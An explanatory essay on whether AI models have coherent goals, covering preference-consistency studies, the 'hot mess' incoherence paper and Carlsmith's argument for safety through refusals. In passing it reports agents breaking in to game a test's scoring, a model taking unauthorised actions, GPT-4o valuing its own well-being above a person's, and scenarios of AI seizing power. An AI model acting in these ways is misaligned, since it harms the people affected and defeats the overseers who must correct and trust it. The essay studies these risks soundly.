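If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each pass has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes every step in the passing attempts more likely and every step in the failing ones less likely. To use the model as an agent, developers run it in a loop where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again.

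Only this last stage closely resembles the early picture, because it is the only one that favours whatever gets results, including methods that nobody would have approved. Even so, it doesn't make the reward the model's goal, as the CoinRun agent showed when it ran past its coin. The model also keeps much of what it learned in earlier stages. Carlsmith thinks this order helps, because a model understands honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its motives, so training can build on those concepts. Evolution couldn't make early humans care about genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

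### Do models have consistent preferences?

The strongest evidence that language models have something like a utility function comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, over and over, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. Then they fitted each model's answers to the formula

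P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is the average utility of a state, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The largest models had circular preferences, like the drinker's, in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight ways to answer the three questions form a circle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

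Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had changed their values. But they were also more averse to gaining power by force.

All of this evidence comes from what models say they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same preferences affect what models do. They found the preferences of seven newer models just as orderly, with the fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked each model to write competition entries: essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked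 either high or low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which reward was attached to each.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" against "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

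The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could clearly do better work when asked, so the null result doesn't mean that their quality was fixed or that the judges couldn't see a difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent rankings are not evidence of a motive. But their test covers only one way a preference might matter. A model might ignore a promise from an imaginary sponsor and still favour certain outcomes when it makes a decision itself. They cite another study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals.

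The rankings may also be less precise than they look. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate how much money a person would pay for different things. If someone would pay £50 for one item and £30 for another, they should be willing to pay £20 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers broke rules like this often enough that no single utility function could reproduce them accurately. However, the models were judging what a person would want, not stating their own preferences.

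### A steady wrong aim, or a mess?

If models pursued wrong goals consistently, their mistakes should point the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same problem at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10:

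| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this for probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its mistakes that came from variance. Even among one model's attempts at the same problem, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally successful, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the pattern.

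The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to go there reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

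The forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that incoherence in this sense is a share of the error and doesn't measure how large the error is. The last two rows of the table have the same incoherence, although the error in the last row is one-ninth as large. A superintelligence that almost never failed could score as highly incoherent if its few failures were random, and this wouldn't stop it from achieving a harmful goal. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones.

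In the comments on the post, the paper's authors agreed that they had overstated some implications, especially in an accompanying blog post, which they revised. They maintained that the result about task length was very robust, and argued that companies work hard to reduce errors in general but do little to change the share that comes from variance. Another critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

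The tasks limit the conclusion more than the definition does. Nearly all of them had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing on these tasks. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. So the experiments are good evidence against the idea that a wrong goal will appear and steadily take over by itself, but very weak evidence about a model that developers have accidentally trained to cheat.

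Incoherence is also a poor guide to power. One commenter on the post observes that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, yet vastly more capable. A system that wastes half its effort on conflicting aims could still overpower people if the other half was enough.

### Agents that run for longer

Newer models are much better at long tasks than the ones Hägele and colleagues tested. METR's time horizon grew at least 270-fold between GPT-4 and an early Claude Mythos Preview. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the failure rate per minute must have fallen by the same factor. Small errors normally build up over a long series of actions, so the newer models must either make far fewer of them or be much better at noticing and correcting them.

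This is evidence that agents increasingly stay on course towards a result, the part of the early picture that language models seemed to lack. It doesn't show whether their remaining failures are random or consistent. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't look like random error, but the agents seemed to care about how one test was scored, which is a much narrower aim than a lasting goal for the world.

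### Safety from refusing

If agents only pursue goals when people ask them to, perhaps developers don't need to give them perfect goals. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, argues that the early writers set the wrong standard. He accepts that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals would probably create a worthless future if it optimised for them extremely hard. He proposes building systems that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" actions, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than systems that anyone would trust to run the future.

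An agent that refuses to do something is judging the action itself rather than its results. An honest agent checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, and doesn't say it if it is. If it instead tried to minimise the number of lies in the world, it might have a reason to take over the world and stop people lying. Similarly, an agent that follows instructions should allow itself to be shut down now, even though it will then be unable to follow later instructions.

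Carlsmith thinks such motives can differ from human ones without causing disaster. A system might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some strange cases. The system is safe as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it meets. He thinks refusing bad actions is more like recognising cats in photographs than like creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with an odd idea of a cat may still sort almost all photographs correctly, but the oddness matters much more when it has to create the image.

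This would make the second step of the argument much easier. Developers would need only reliable refusals in a limited range of situations, rather than a complete account of human values. Zhou and Ackerman's results give the idea some support. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which training had probably taught them to avoid, but no better work for the causes they ranked highly. In these models, trained aversions seem to affect behaviour more than general preferences do.

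However, people also want agents that get results. An agent told to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law will make less than one allowed to break it, so as it gets better at finding profit, it also gets better at finding ways around the restriction. Carlsmith considers this one of two main problems, the other being how much weight to give refusals. If an aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, and if it is absolute, the agent may become too cautious to be useful.

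A simple calculation illustrates the pressure. Suppose an agent can find several harmful plans that would serve its task better than any honest one, and that it independently recognises and refuses each with the same probability. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (probability of refusing each plan)^(number of plans)

| Harmful plans the agent finds | Refuses each with 99% probability | Refuses each with 99.9% probability |
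|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A refusal that works in nearly every case like sorting photographs can therefore fail against a strong search. The comparison with photographs holds only while few dangerous plans are available or the agent isn't looking for them. Real refusals are not independent, and an agent that cares about honesty might refuse every dishonest plan for the same reason, which would make the risk much smaller than in the table. An agent that had only learned a list of forbidden actions would be closer to the table. GPT-6.1 Astra was persistent and also took unauthorised actions, which suggests that the tension is real, though one model isn't enough to establish how strong it is.

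Carlsmith replies that developers can also reduce the number of harmful plans that would succeed, by limiting what an agent can do and ensuring that failed attempts leave it worse off. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares treat seizing power as having almost no downside for the machine, so that the slightest preference for power is enough to make it try. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is less plausible for the systems that come before it. He hopes those systems will follow instructions well enough to help people find better methods. He still thinks that building a superintelligence whose safety depended on refusals nobody understood would be extremely dangerous.
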